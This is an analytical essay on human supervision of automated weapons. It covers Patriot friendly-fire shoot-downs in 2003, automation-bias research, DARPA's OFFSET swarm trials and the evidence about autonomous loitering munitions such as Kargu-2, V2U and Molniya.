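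Operators deciding whether to fire on a track the computer had called hostile needed to know how often that classification was wrong. In the 2003 war, almost one in five of the tracks they fired on was an ally. The record for anti-radiation missiles was worse. All nine correct engagements were of ballistic missiles, so the only time an American battery fired at a supposed anti-radiation missile, it hit the Tornado. According to FlightGlobal, the battery had successfully engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the previous day. That success was good evidence that the computer could recognise ballistic missiles, but it gave the crew little reason to trust the anti-radiation missile symbol they saw next.

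The Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* quotes the physicist and Patriot critic Theodore Postol, who argued that there was no reason to fire at any aeroplane with the Iraqi air force grounded. This was sensible, but it wouldn't have helped a crew whose screen showed a missile. Tighter criteria for missiles would have helped, and so would agreed corridors for returning aircraft, which the Defense Science Board recommended. The Board also urged the military to fix the encrypted IFF, which had performed poorly in many exercises before the war.

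### Trust and attention

Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's study, described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He was worried about automation bias and the related problem of declining vigilance, where people get worse at noticing rare events the longer they watch for them.

The British psychologist Norman Mackworth measured this decline in the 1940s. He asked volunteers to watch a pointer that moved round a dial in regular steps and to report the occasional double step. They missed about 16 per cent of the double steps in the first half-hour of a two-hour watch and more than a quarter after that.

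The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested automation bias in an experiment published in 1999. Students monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed its advice about 65 per cent of the time, even though reliable instruments contradicted it.

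Students in a laboratory have less training than a Patriot crew and less at stake. Unlike students who ignored a correct gauge, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did check the computer's classification. They sent an IFF signal, and the lack of a reply seemed to confirm it. The information that would have contradicted the classification was in a code they hadn't loaded and at a headquarters they could barely reach. Automation bias probably made them quicker to accept the symbol, as the Army's training encouraged them to do, but a more sceptical crew could have done little more than take longer to decide.

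Poor vigilance matters more for what the crews knew before the shoot-downs than for how quickly they reacted, because both crews noticed the tracks at once and acted on them. A crew that has followed the air traffic for the past hour may remember that friendly jets return along a particular route, while a crew that looks up at an alarm has only the icon to go on. In a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Army officers acknowledged that operators had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills needed to keep track of other air traffic had weakened.

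### Why supervision may need more training

Hawley argues that automation often increases the amount of training needed, although many people expect it to do the opposite. A supervisor has to know how to find, identify and engage a target, just like an operator who fires by hand, and also how the software produces its results and when they are likely to be wrong. Because the computer handles the routine cases, supervisors get less practice and their skills fade. The cases left for them are the unusual ones, which are the hardest to reproduce in a simulator.

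After 1991, according to Hawley, the Army cut the training of Patriot operators and put less experienced people in the crews. Its own investigators later criticised "rote drills" that taught crews to carry out procedures quickly without questioning what was on the screen. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley writes that operators need several years of full-time work to become competent, but that the Army usually moves them to other jobs before then. He argues that a supervised weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

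The evidence for his claim is good but indirect, because none of it compares crews who had the same training but used different modes. After a later test of Patriot software, the Pentagon's head of operational testing concluded that the system demanded more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. A senior warrant officer on the Army's investigating team told Hawley that his 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war. Ukrainian soldiers can reportedly learn to use a drone's autonomous functions in less than a day, but learning when to distrust the software takes longer.

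Hawley also admits that training has limits. He writes that people are very poor at monitoring for long periods and that expecting them to do it reliably is in many respects unreasonable. More expertise would help an operator judge a suspicious track, but it wouldn't keep anyone alert through a whole night. An army needs shorter shifts, exercises with false alarms, or work that involves the crew before the alarm sounds to keep them alert.

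### What changed after 2003

The US Air Force, which controls Patriot's engagements, reacted to the F/A-18's loss by forbidding the batteries to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because permission could come too late to intercept a ballistic missile. Iraq happened not to fire any more ballistic missiles. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

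The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent to each engagement. It offers the same protection as keeping the system on standby, without the risk that an order to "get ready" might launch a missile. The Army also tried moving the decision to fire from the two-person van to a larger command post with a fuller view of the air traffic. It added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews to question the computer's classifications.

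The British inquiry's recommendations dealt mostly with the aircraft and with planning. The senior officer who reviewed it wanted every aircraft to test its IFF with a ground station after take-off, and the Tornado to warn its crew of any IFF failure. These measures are meant to reveal a failure before a Patriot crew has to identify the aircraft, which is probably more reliable than expecting the Patriot crew to spot the error in under a minute.

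The results were mixed. According to Hawley, operators in a 2006 test of new Patriot software still shot down friendly aircraft "all-too-frequently" in simulated battles. In 2017 he wrote that similar mistakes still happened in tests, especially when events departed from the script. He also said the Army had changed the content of its courses without making them much longer.

### How much time a veto takes

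The case for automatic fire starts with the speed of the attack. A missile detected 3 kilometres away and flying at 300 metres per second arrives in ten seconds. An operator facing several threats at once must divide the available time between them.

| Threat | Detected at | Time until arrival | Time per object for one operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| One missile at 300 m/s | 3 km | 10 s | 10 s |
| One missile at 300 m/s | 15 km | 50 s | 50 s |
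| Twenty drones at 50 m/s | 2 km | 40 s | 2 s |
| Twenty drones at 50 m/s | 10 km | 200 s | 10 s |
| Twenty drones at 50 m/s | 20 km | 400 s | 20 s |

The operator gets only part of this time. Suppose the radar needs two seconds to establish the missile's path, the defenders have to hit it at least 600 metres away, and their interceptor flies at 900 metres per second. They must launch by the time the missile is 800 metres away, 7.3 seconds after it appears. That leaves the operator 5.3 seconds to read the screen, decide and press a button. With the twenty drones at 2 kilometres, a slower interceptor could easily reduce the operator's time for each drone from two seconds to about one.

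Approval and veto take about the same time, but they have opposite results when the operator is too slow. If the weapon needs approval, it holds its fire and the threat gets through. If the operator has only a veto, it fires, and a friendly aircraft may die. The better default depends on how likely the track is to be hostile and how much harm each mistake would do. If *p* is the chance that it is hostile, *H* the expected harm from letting a hostile object through and *F* the harm from shooting down a friendly one, firing without waiting does less harm when:

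*p × H > (1 − p) × F*

With the record of 2003, *p* is 9 in 11, so firing is the better default if an Iraqi missile that got through would do more than about a fifth of the harm of shooting down an allied aircraft. A ballistic missile that hit a crowded base could have killed far more people than the three who died in the two aircraft, and commanders feared chemical warheads. The automatic mode may well have saved more lives than its errors took. This calculation assumes that waiting would have let the missiles through, and it uses the same *p* for every kind of track. For supposed anti-radiation missiles *p* was much lower, which is a good reason to let the system fire by itself at ballistic missiles and require approval for everything else.

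Despite his criticism, Hawley supports automatic fire against a saturation attack, in which an enemy sends more missiles than people can handle one by one. He warns that operators can also fail by trusting the system too little and holding it back. The Defense Science Board agreed that heavy missile attacks would need a largely automatic Patriot, but considered the design poorly suited to a war with nine enemy missiles and thousands of friendly flights. A person who overrides the computer can also make things worse, as happened on the USS *Vincennes*, where officers misread what their combat system had correctly detected.

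### Octopus and the cost of approving each shot

Ukraine faces the kind of attacks Patriot was designed to stop, but mostly from cheap drones. The Cipher Brief describes Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor drone designed to detect and destroy Russian drones without a person approving each interception. The article argues that requiring approval during a mass attack could lead to more military and civilian deaths than letting a supervised system fire within fractions of a second under rules set in advance. American policy similarly allows supervised systems to defend against attacks that leave people too little time to respond.

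For example, if an operator takes four seconds to approve each interception and twenty drones arrive within 40 seconds, the operator can approve only ten interceptions. The other ten drones get through even if every interceptor hits. Launching interceptors automatically removes this limit.

But by the same arithmetic, operators would sometimes have time to approve launches. If radar or observers detect the drones at 20 kilometres, one operator has 20 seconds for each, and a second operator would double that. An operator could also approve a whole group at once, after checking that no friendly aircraft is in the area. If the link works, a supervisor can still call off an interceptor drone while it flies to its target, whereas a gun might hit within fractions of a second of firing. Automatic launches are most needed when drones appear late and in large numbers.

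The Cipher Brief gives no figures for how many drones Octopus has shot down, how often it picks the wrong target or how closely its operators watch, so the argument about saved lives is sound in principle but untested for this weapon. Ukraine has one advantage over the coalition of 2003, because airliners have stayed out of its airspace since the Russian invasion of 2022 and many of the friendly objects an interceptor might hit by mistake are uncrewed. The Ukrainian military still has to keep its helicopters and jets away from the interceptors, or give the software a reliable way to recognise them.

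### Objects and people

Defence against missiles and drones is easier to automate than attacks on people, mainly because a machine can measure what makes the target dangerous. An object flying towards a ship at 300 metres per second is a threat regardless of intent. A person walking towards a soldier may be attacking, fleeing, surrendering or looking for a child, and telling these apart requires understanding intent and context. A missile also can't surrender or be wounded, so its status under the law of war doesn't change while the interceptor is in flight.

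The setting of air defence also suits automatic fire under human supervision. Crews usually defend a fixed place or a ship, know which direction the threats come from, and can tell friendly pilots which routes to avoid. They can switch the automatic mode on for an attack and off afterwards. If they wait too long to fire, the missile hits them, whereas soldiers considering an attack on a person can often watch for longer or let the person go.

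A mistaken shot at an uncrewed object usually destroys only the object, although falling wreckage can hurt people on the ground. The victims of 2003 died because Patriot's computer classified crewed aircraft as uncrewed targets. One jet with two people aboard matched the software's description of a missile. A rule that lets a weapon fire freely at uncrewed objects therefore protects people only if the weapon can tell which objects have people inside.

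## One operator supervising many robots: the DARPA swarm trials

An army short of soldiers gains little from a robot that needs its own full-time operator. Teleoperation moves the driver away from the danger but still requires a driver, and often other people too. NC-13 used five people to run three robots in its night attack of 2026, and a Reaper needs a crew of three. Bush and Wang (2017), in *Autonomous Robot Control via Autonomy Levels*, call teleoperated systems "labor intensive" for this reason. Supporters of autonomy argue that one person can run dozens of robots if the robots can operate on their own for most of a mission. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tested this idea in November 2021 with swarms of around 100 small robots in a mock town.

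### How many robots one person can handle

Researchers call the number of robots that one person can run at once the fan-out. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, give a formula that simplifies to:

*robots per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1*

Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it, including working out what is going on. If a robot can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, the operator can attend to four others before returning to it, so the fan-out is 60/15 + 1 = 5 robots. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that the operator never rests and that no two robots need help at the same time.

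A teleoperated robot has a neglect time of zero, so its operator can run only one. Terminal guidance barely changes this. If an FPV drone flies for 20 minutes and steers itself for the last minute, the fan-out is 1/19 + 1, or about 1.05 drones per operator.

Software that plans the robot's work helps more. In a search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) found a fan-out of 1.66 for a robot without planning software and 2.30 for one with it. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes earlier tests with simulated search robots, in which the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight. *FleetScape* (2026), a civilian study, reached a similar number for inspection drones. In its pilot tests, each drone needed attention once every 263 seconds on average, including the roughly 25 seconds the interaction took. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10.6 drones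 per person. The researchers then tested fleets of 5, 10 and 15.

These results suggest a limit of roughly ten robots for an operator who attends to each one separately. To supervise many more, the operator has to command them in groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a commander spends 60 seconds giving one order to 20 robots, which then work on their own for ten minutes. The interaction time is only 3 seconds per robot, and the fan-out is 201. But if each robot also gets stuck once in those ten minutes and needs 15 seconds of individual help, the fan-out drops to 34.

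### The mock town at Fort Campbell

DARPA started its OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics programme, or OFFSET, in 2017 to let small infantry units use swarms of up to 250 air and ground robots in cities. The last exercise took place at Fort Campbell, an army base on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee. According to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021), two teams, led by the arms companies Raytheon and Northrop Grumman, brought more than 300 robots between them.

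The training site was about 300 metres across, with some 45 buildings, trees, kerbs and power lines. In the scenario, an enemy was developing a weaponised disease there, and the swarm had to scout the town, find the important targets and seize them. Printed markers, which work like QR codes, stood for fighters, civilians, bombs and medics. The robots carried Bluetooth transmitters instead of weapons. A robot could "neutralise" a fighter by getting close enough, and a fighter or bomb could neutralise a robot in the same way. The robot then had to stop its task until a medic revived it.

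Raytheon's commander wore a virtual-reality headset and saw the town as a three-dimensional model. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, describe three ways of giving orders:

- The commander could launch a phase of a plan written before the mission, which sent out many robots at once.
- The commander could pick a tactic from a menu, such as watching a building, forming a cordon or exploring indoors. Software then chose suitable robots nearby, and each robot planned its own route.
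- The commander could select particular robots and tell them to go somewhere, stop or return.

Julie Adams, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, compared choosing a tactic to a quarterback choosing a play, according to engineers.scot's *swarm of more than 100 drones controlled by one person* (2024). Northrop Grumman's operator sketched orders with a mouse on a laptop map. In one mission, nine tactics were enough to send out every available robot. But the company's ground robots couldn't judge their position precisely enough to enter buildings, so its swarm mostly scouted and took little part in the later phases.

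### How many of the robots set out

On 16 November, with visitors watching, Raytheon's team tried to send out every robot it had. Of 91 physical robots, 74 (81 per cent) set out in the first 35 minutes, many of them more than once. Two days later the team had 140 physical and 50 simulated robots, and two commanders sent out 110 of the 190 (58 per cent). The robots that didn't set out had not necessarily failed, since the commanders may not have called on every robot. The figures also overstate how many robots were useful, because the mock enemy neutralised many soon after launch and others blocked each other's way.

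The day in between went worse. Wind gusts reached 28 miles per hour, and the mobile-phone network that linked the robots to the commander kept failing, so hardly any physical robots moved for an hour and a half. When the team finally launched its swarm, the older drones began to fall out of the sky.

Press reports gave higher totals. C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment* reports that one Raytheon operator controlled 130 physical and 30 simulated drones. Adams and colleagues list no shift that matches this. Their highest figure for physical robots under one commander is 118, which was the plan for the day of the high winds. Their list doesn't cover the whole exercise, so C4ISRNET may have meant another shift. Northrop Grumman says its operator controlled 174 robots, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. Before the exercise, Janes had reported that both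 companies would attempt more than 200.

### How hard the commanders worked

Adams and her co-authors, who belonged to the Raytheon team, measured the strain on its commanders. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, while a microphone recorded speech and a meter recorded noise. Every five seconds, software used these signals to score mental, physical, speech and hearing load, and combined the results into an overall score from 0 to 100. A score of 60 or more counted as overload.

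The commanders passed that threshold in 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, or 3.1 per cent, which is about half an hour out of 17 hours. (The paper gives 3.2 per cent, apparently because it divided by the number of normal estimates instead of the total.) But the overload was concentrated in a few difficult periods. While the visitors watched on 16 November, the commander was overloaded in 16.2 per cent of the estimates.

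The longest overload, 4 minutes and 15 seconds, came on the windy day, when the commander was trying to get a faulty system to carry out orders to just 30 simulated robots. During the final shift, which had the largest swarm, the commander whom the researchers measured was never overloaded, although he was sharing the work with a colleague. The number of robots seems to have mattered less than how often a person had to fix a problem.

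The scores are rough. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so for visual load the researchers used an average from a model of one person supervising one aircraft. That part of the score couldn't rise when the commander's view became crowded. Stress also raised the commanders' heart rates, which made their physical load look higher than it was.

A bigger weakness is that the study had only two commanders. Both had helped develop the system, had worked on it since 2017 and used its interface several hours a week. Their results are good evidence that an expert can direct about 100 small robots, but they are little help in predicting how well a soldier who has just finished a course would do.

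One of the two commanders said he felt "red lined" when he had to choose robots individually. The software that assigned robots mixed up real and simulated drones, so he had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew near the launch area. Of the commanders' tasks, this was probably the most like authorising individual shots, because he had to check each choice and an error could injure someone.

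### The people around the operator

Northrop Grumman used 12 or 13 people to run 174 robots, or about 14 robots per person. Besides the operator, a commander made the plan, an engineer watched the network and the robots' condition, a field officer organised launches and recoveries, and eight or nine people handled the robots and kept the site safe. Taranta and colleagues write that a swarm raises the number of robots per soldier from one to more than 150, but that ratio leaves out the people supporting the operator.

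That is still far better than NC-13's three robots for five people, but Raytheon's robots did easier work. They cost between $750 and $3,900 each and mostly looked for markers, whereas NC-13's had to cross miles of mined ground under attack. Some of the OFFSET staff were there only because it was a test, and Taranta and colleagues expect the robots to need less field support as the technology matures.

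Charging the batteries would still be a large job. Raytheon's drones flew for 10 to 20 minutes on each battery. At 15 minutes per battery, keeping 81 drones in the air would take more than 300 battery changes an hour. One company at the exercise showed a trailer that launches, recovers and charges up to 80 drones automatically. But it has only two landing pads, and Taranta and colleagues think it suits a steady flow of drones better than a mass launch.

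DARPA's programme manager, Timothy Chung, said after the exercise that swarm capabilities were "rapidly nearing availability for future operations". Five years later, NC-13 still gave each robot its own operator. The Lava regiment's self-driving run of nearly 20 kilometres suggests that one operator could supervise more robots. At 8 km/h, that would be a neglect time of about two and a half hours for driving, but the operator still had to watch for mines and ambushes. Automation made the job easier but didn't reduce the crew, and it will do so only if the operator can safely stop watching.

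### When every robot asks permission to fire

Fan-out is usually calculated for robots that need help with moving or searching. With armed robots and a human in the loop, the operator must also spend time deciding whether to fire. In a swarm of 100, if each robot finds a possible target about once every 17 minutes, the operator gets about six requests a minute. At 15 seconds each, these requests take 90 seconds of attention every minute.

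| Requests per minute | Attention needed at 15 s each | Effect on one operator |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 s | Half the operator's time is left for running the swarm |
| 4 | 60 s | No time is left for anything else |
| 6 | 90 s | The queue grows by two a minute, or each decision gets 10 s |
| 12 | 180 s | The queue grows by eight a minute, or each decision gets 5 s |

If six requests arrive each minute and the operator spends 15 seconds on each, 20 are waiting after ten minutes, and the newest will wait five minutes for an answer. By then the person in the picture may have left, surrendered or walked into a crowd. The operator can avoid the queue only by deciding faster, which encourages automation bias and can turn approval into a formality. Even 15 seconds is a short time to judge a target, given that a whole team in Kabul had about two minutes to study the courtyard and missed a child.

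Adding operators would help, but it would reduce the saving in manpower. Two people could just about handle six requests a minute if the requests came evenly, but they would probably come in bursts, since several robots would often find the same group of people at once. Firing decisions also lower the limit for smaller fleets. If each drone in *FleetScape* had needed one 15-second firing decision in every 263-second cycle, one person could have run 6.6 drones instead of 10.6.

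Some experiments favour giving the operator only a veto. *An Overview of Humans and Autonomy for Military Environments* (Barnes, Chen and colleagues, 2013) describes a simulation in which pedestrians crossed a robot's path and software chose the robot's response under set rules. Operators who could override the software got more responses right than those who had to approve each one, because the second group too often rejected good advice. Requiring approval therefore doesn't always improve decisions. But these operators had time to step in, and an overloaded operator supervising a hundred armed robots would not.

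A commander could also authorise attacks on a whole building or street at once, much as Raytheon's commander launched a whole phase of the plan. That removes the queue, but nobody approves the individual targets, so the human is on the loop at best. One OFFSET commander said that even without weapons, "a single signal misstep can have very negative consequences".

### Weapons, civilians and jamming

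OFFSET can't establish how many armed robots one person can supervise, because it left out most of what makes that job hard. The trials used no live weapons, so the commanders didn't have to decide whether to kill anyone. They could accept a wrong order or a late answer as a setback in an exercise, and nobody could measure how much more carefully and slowly they would have worked if an error or delay could have killed someone.

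The robots also used the markers to tell fighters from civilians. A robot's camera read a marker's number, and the software looked up which it meant. With real people the software would make more mistakes, and the commander would have to check its answers. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that this could increase the commander's workload. They had tried live video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors, because the images were poor, bandwidth was limited and robots often lost contact. Inside buildings the robots had no connection at all, so with that equipment a commander could not have looked at a person in a room before authorising a shot.

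The exercise also had no enemy jamming the radio links, although the network's own failures give some idea of what jamming would do. At one point the positions on the commander's display were at least half a minute old, and he kept giving orders. "We were flying blind", he said. Northrop Grumman's robots passed messages to one another instead of relying on a central station, which should make their network harder to break, but nobody tried to jam it.

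Jamming would also undermine the fan-out calculation, which assumes that robots need help at different times. A jammer can cut off dozens of robots at once, and adding operators would not help because they could not reach the robots either.

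## Weapons that choose their targets after launch: Kargu-2 and V2U

A few weapons go further than terminal guidance. With a human out of the loop, they search for a target after launch and attack whatever matches their programming. Israel has made such a weapon for decades. Claims about newer ones that recognise vehicles, buildings or people are much harder to check. Investigators need evidence both that nobody could intervene and that software chose the target, because a drone beyond its operator's control may still be flying to a point that a person picked.

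### Harpy

Harpy is a small propeller-driven aircraft with a warhead, which Israel Aerospace Industries designed to destroy air defence radars. A crew launches it from a truck towards an area where they expect to find enemy radars, without needing to know their locations. Harpy circles over the area and compares the radar signals it receives with a stored library of enemy radars. If a signal matches, Harpy dives at the source. Scharre and Horowitz give it as an example of an autonomous weapon already in service.

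Air defence radars are among the easiest targets for a machine to recognise, because few civilian objects emit similar signals. But Harpy's receiver can't detect people standing next to a radar, or whether the enemy has put the radar on a hospital roof. The crew have to consider these risks before launch, and their information may be out of date by the time Harpy dives. A later Israeli weapon, Harop, adds a camera and a data link so that an operator can choose the target and call off the attack.

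### Kargu-2 in Libya

Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter with an explosive charge, made by the Turkish company STM. It is famous because of a few sentences in a UN Panel of Experts report, published in March 2021, on the fighting in Libya. In 2020, the Turkish-backed government in Tripoli drove back the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drone aircraft or lethal autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops. It said the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

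Many people took this to mean that a robot had autonomously killed someone for the first time. *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine*, a 2026 opinion piece in The Straits Times, still says the panel found that a Turkish drone had attacked retreating fighters without any human decision.

The panel described how the weapons were programmed, but it didn't identify an attack in which a Kargu-2 had chosen the target, or anyone who had died in one. It also mentioned the Kargu-2 together with remotely piloted aircraft and other munitions, so readers can't tell which of them hit which convoy. The panel's job was to monitor the arms embargo on Libya, and for that purpose Turkey's supply of the weapon mattered much more than the mode its operators had used.

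STM's chief executive denied the story in 2021, telling Nikkei Asia that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. But the company had a reputation to protect, and it had advertised image processing and machine learning for use in attacks. Such software might be able to pick a target, or might only help an operator follow one. A Kargu-2 may have chosen a target for itself in Libya, but there is no good public evidence that one did.

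### What investigators found in the V2U

The evidence about Russia's V2U is better because Ukrainians have taken the drone apart. According to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025), Russia first used it in combat in Ukraine's Sumy region in February 2025. The propeller-driven drone carries a 2.9-kilogram warhead and has an estimated range of 40 to 80 kilometres. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who examines captured drones and advises the government, said Russia was launching 30 to 50 a day by mid-May.

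Ukraine's military intelligence directorate published a list of the drone's parts that June. Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, quotes its description of the V2U's key feature as the "ability to autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence". The parts suggest how this would work:

- A camera films the ground, and a computer compares the picture with images stored on a 128-gigabyte drive. This lets the drone find its way where jamming blocks satellite navigation. A laser sensor that points downwards may help by measuring the shape of the terrain.
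- The computer is built around a Jetson Orin, a module that the American company Nvidia sells for robots and other machines that process images.
- The software reportedly includes YOLOv5, a widely available program for detecting objects, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. Programs of this kind draw a box around part of the picture and attach a category and a score, such as "truck, 0.8". The designers decide which categories the drone should attack and how high the score has to be.

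Early V2Us also had a modem, and the ones Ukrainian intelligence examined carried a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator. A Russian pilot could therefore control them manually over Ukraine's phone network. CSIS reports that wrecks from June and July 2025 contained modems, but those from October and November had no modem or other external communication system.

A drone needs a receiver to obey a command to change course and a transmitter to show anyone what its camera sees. If the later V2Us were built without these parts, no operator had control of them after launch. An explosion might have destroyed the parts in one wreck, but that becomes less likely as more wrecks turn up without them.

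However, missing parts aren't proof of who chose the target. A cruise missile with no data link can't be controlled after launch either, but it flies to coordinates that a person entered. The Jetson isn't proof either, because a drone needs a capable computer just to navigate by comparing pictures. The Insider reports that Ukraine found the same module in a new Russian cruise missile. The detection software is stronger evidence, since a drone that only had to reach a fixed point would have little use for a program that finds trucks. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous weapon, and both the conclusion and its caution seem justified.

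The best-known V2U attack is weaker evidence of autonomous target selection than it first appears. In May 2025, according to Beskrestnov, seven V2Us attacked the village of Velykyi Burluk in the Kharkiv region. He said they had apparently detected vehicles near a parcel office and people at a market, formed a circle and dived. Each had coloured markings on its wings, which he thought helped the drones recognise one another. CSIS treats the attack as a case of autonomous target selection by a group. But wrecks from the following two months still had modems, so a pilot may have chosen the market, or at least seen it and let the attack go ahead.

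If the software did choose the target, Long War Journal suggests that it may have failed to tell civilian vehicles from military ones, or that the Russians may have programmed it to attack civilian vehicles because Ukrainian troops often drive them. In the second case, the software would have worked as intended, and the people who programmed it would have ignored the principle of distinction.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

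On the afternoon of 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded at a petrol station in the southern Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The first reports didn't mention artificial intelligence. Pryamyi's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station* reported the regional head's statement that the drone had killed two people and injured nine, including an eight-year-old boy. The death toll later rose to three: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

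Three days earlier, Beskrestnov had warned that Russia was using large numbers of an autonomous version of the Molniya in Zaporizhzhia, according to Levytska (2026) in *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*. The Molniya is a foam and plywood attack drone that originally cost about $300. Ordinary models already had terminal guidance. The new version had a camera and a computer but no control antenna.

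In August, the New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) connected this version to the deaths. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the team that had examined the wreckage told Kramer that people had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station. At the station, its software chose the exact object to hit, most likely the propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise. The drone failed to get round a building, crashed into a wall and exploded before reaching them.

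Several summaries left out these details. Semafor's headline was *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026). OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, says the drone "independently selected and struck a gas station". According to Kramer, people selected the station, and the drone missed whatever its software had selected there. McAuliffe more accurately describes the drone as partly autonomous.

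The Molniya was still an autonomous weapon system, but it made only a narrow choice. Russian operators decided to attack a petrol station in a city, and local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its autonomous drones at civilian objects such as pumps and propane tanks, as well as at army recruitment centres. A remotely piloted drone sent to the same station would have raised the same question about distinction. The strike also does not show that the software mistook a person or a civilian object for something else, since the drone killed the three people by failing to steer round a wall.

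The lack of an operator may have mattered in the last few seconds. A pilot watching live video might have avoided the wall, or seen Bubynets running and turned away, though a pilot with orders to burn a petrol station might have carried on.

The evidence that nobody was flying the drone is fairly strong. It was one of a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting, so a pilot would have had no picture to steer by. The exception would be a drone trailing a fibre-optic cable, which would have left its reel in the wreckage. The Ukrainians also said the data on the Nvidia module was unencrypted, and they could see the terrain images and code listing the types of target.

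Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. Times reporters saw two other drones that had come down without exploding and photographed their modules, which Nvidia identified as Jetson Orins. But Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that no wreckage of the drone that killed the three people appears in the article. No one has published the code either, so the claim about propane tanks depends on the Ukrainian investigators. More wrecks may be hard to obtain. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reports that an intercepted Molniya of this type had a circuit meant to blow it up if anyone opened the cover.

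Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. "Documented" is an important qualification. Beskrestnov says V2Us attacked petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026, according to Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026). Many of the public claims about Russian autonomous drones come from him. He knows the hardware well but works for one side in the war.

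### Ukraine's own claims

In June 2026 New Scientist reported that Ukrainian drones had killed soldiers without human oversight two years earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) summarises the claim that ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they met, and that two Russian soldiers died. The journal's later *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, just west of Bakhmut, and still treats it as unconfirmed.

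This claim is supported by much less evidence than the Ukrainian findings about the V2U. It comes from people in Ukraine's drone industry, who can gain customers from such a story, and no outside investigator has reported examining the drones. If the drones had no link, as the industry source said, someone else must have observed the result. McAuliffe adds that reports of pre-programming raise doubts about whether the drones selected their own targets.

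If the account is true, though, the Ukrainian test gave software a wider choice of targets than the Russians did at the petrol station. Operators who tell a drone to attack anything in an area rely on everyone there being an enemy who hasn't surrendered. Velez-Green's defence of the SGR-A1 depended on a fence keeping civilians out of the Demilitarized Zone, and a front line has no such fence.

*Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, acknowledged test strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea with another drone that chooses its own targets and has no radio link to a pilot. Ukraine hasn't put it into mass production. A minister's admission is better evidence than a sales claim, but Fedorov had a reason to show progress because he wanted robots to replace most front-line infantry. Meduza notes that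 nobody has reported any deaths from these tests.

Most of the excitement on the Ukrainian side is about Hornet, a one-way attack drone from the American company Perennial Autonomy. Ukraine used more than 10,000 of them in three months, according to Rozouvan's *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (2026). They have a range of over 200 kilometres, and many hunt trucks on the roads that supply Russian forces. Euromaidan Press' *So many Ukrainian AI drones are hunting Russian trucks* (2026) reports that the onboard software finds targets and steers the drone to a strike "all by itself". The Straits Times piece also describes Hornets attacking "without human intervention".

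Hornet doesn't pass the test that the late V2Us pass. Euromaidan Press also reports it sends video to its operators, and Forces News says it communicates with them once it is far behind Russian lines. An operator who receives video may have to approve the attack, may only be able to stop it, or may just be watching. Khomenko, in *Ukraine’s “Hornet” Drone Is Now Hunting Russian Trucks on Its Own*, relied on social media footage of trucks blowing up, which looks the same in all three cases.

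A source close to Perennial Autonomy, Hornet's manufacturer, told Janes that the company doesn't support fully autonomous selection or engagement of targets, but the source was discussing its smaller drone, Bumblebee. Hornet may well leave the choice to an operator too, though Rozouvan describes Hornet's tracking system as capable of autonomous detection and engagement. As with the SGR-A1, a software setting may determine whether an operator makes the choice.

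By the same test, if the Molniya counts as autonomous, so does a Ukrainian drone that uses X-Drone's software to choose one oil tank among several at a depot. An oil depot that supplies an army is usually easier to justify as a target than a city petrol station, but people choose which site to attack before launch.

### Could a machine obey the law of war better than a soldier?

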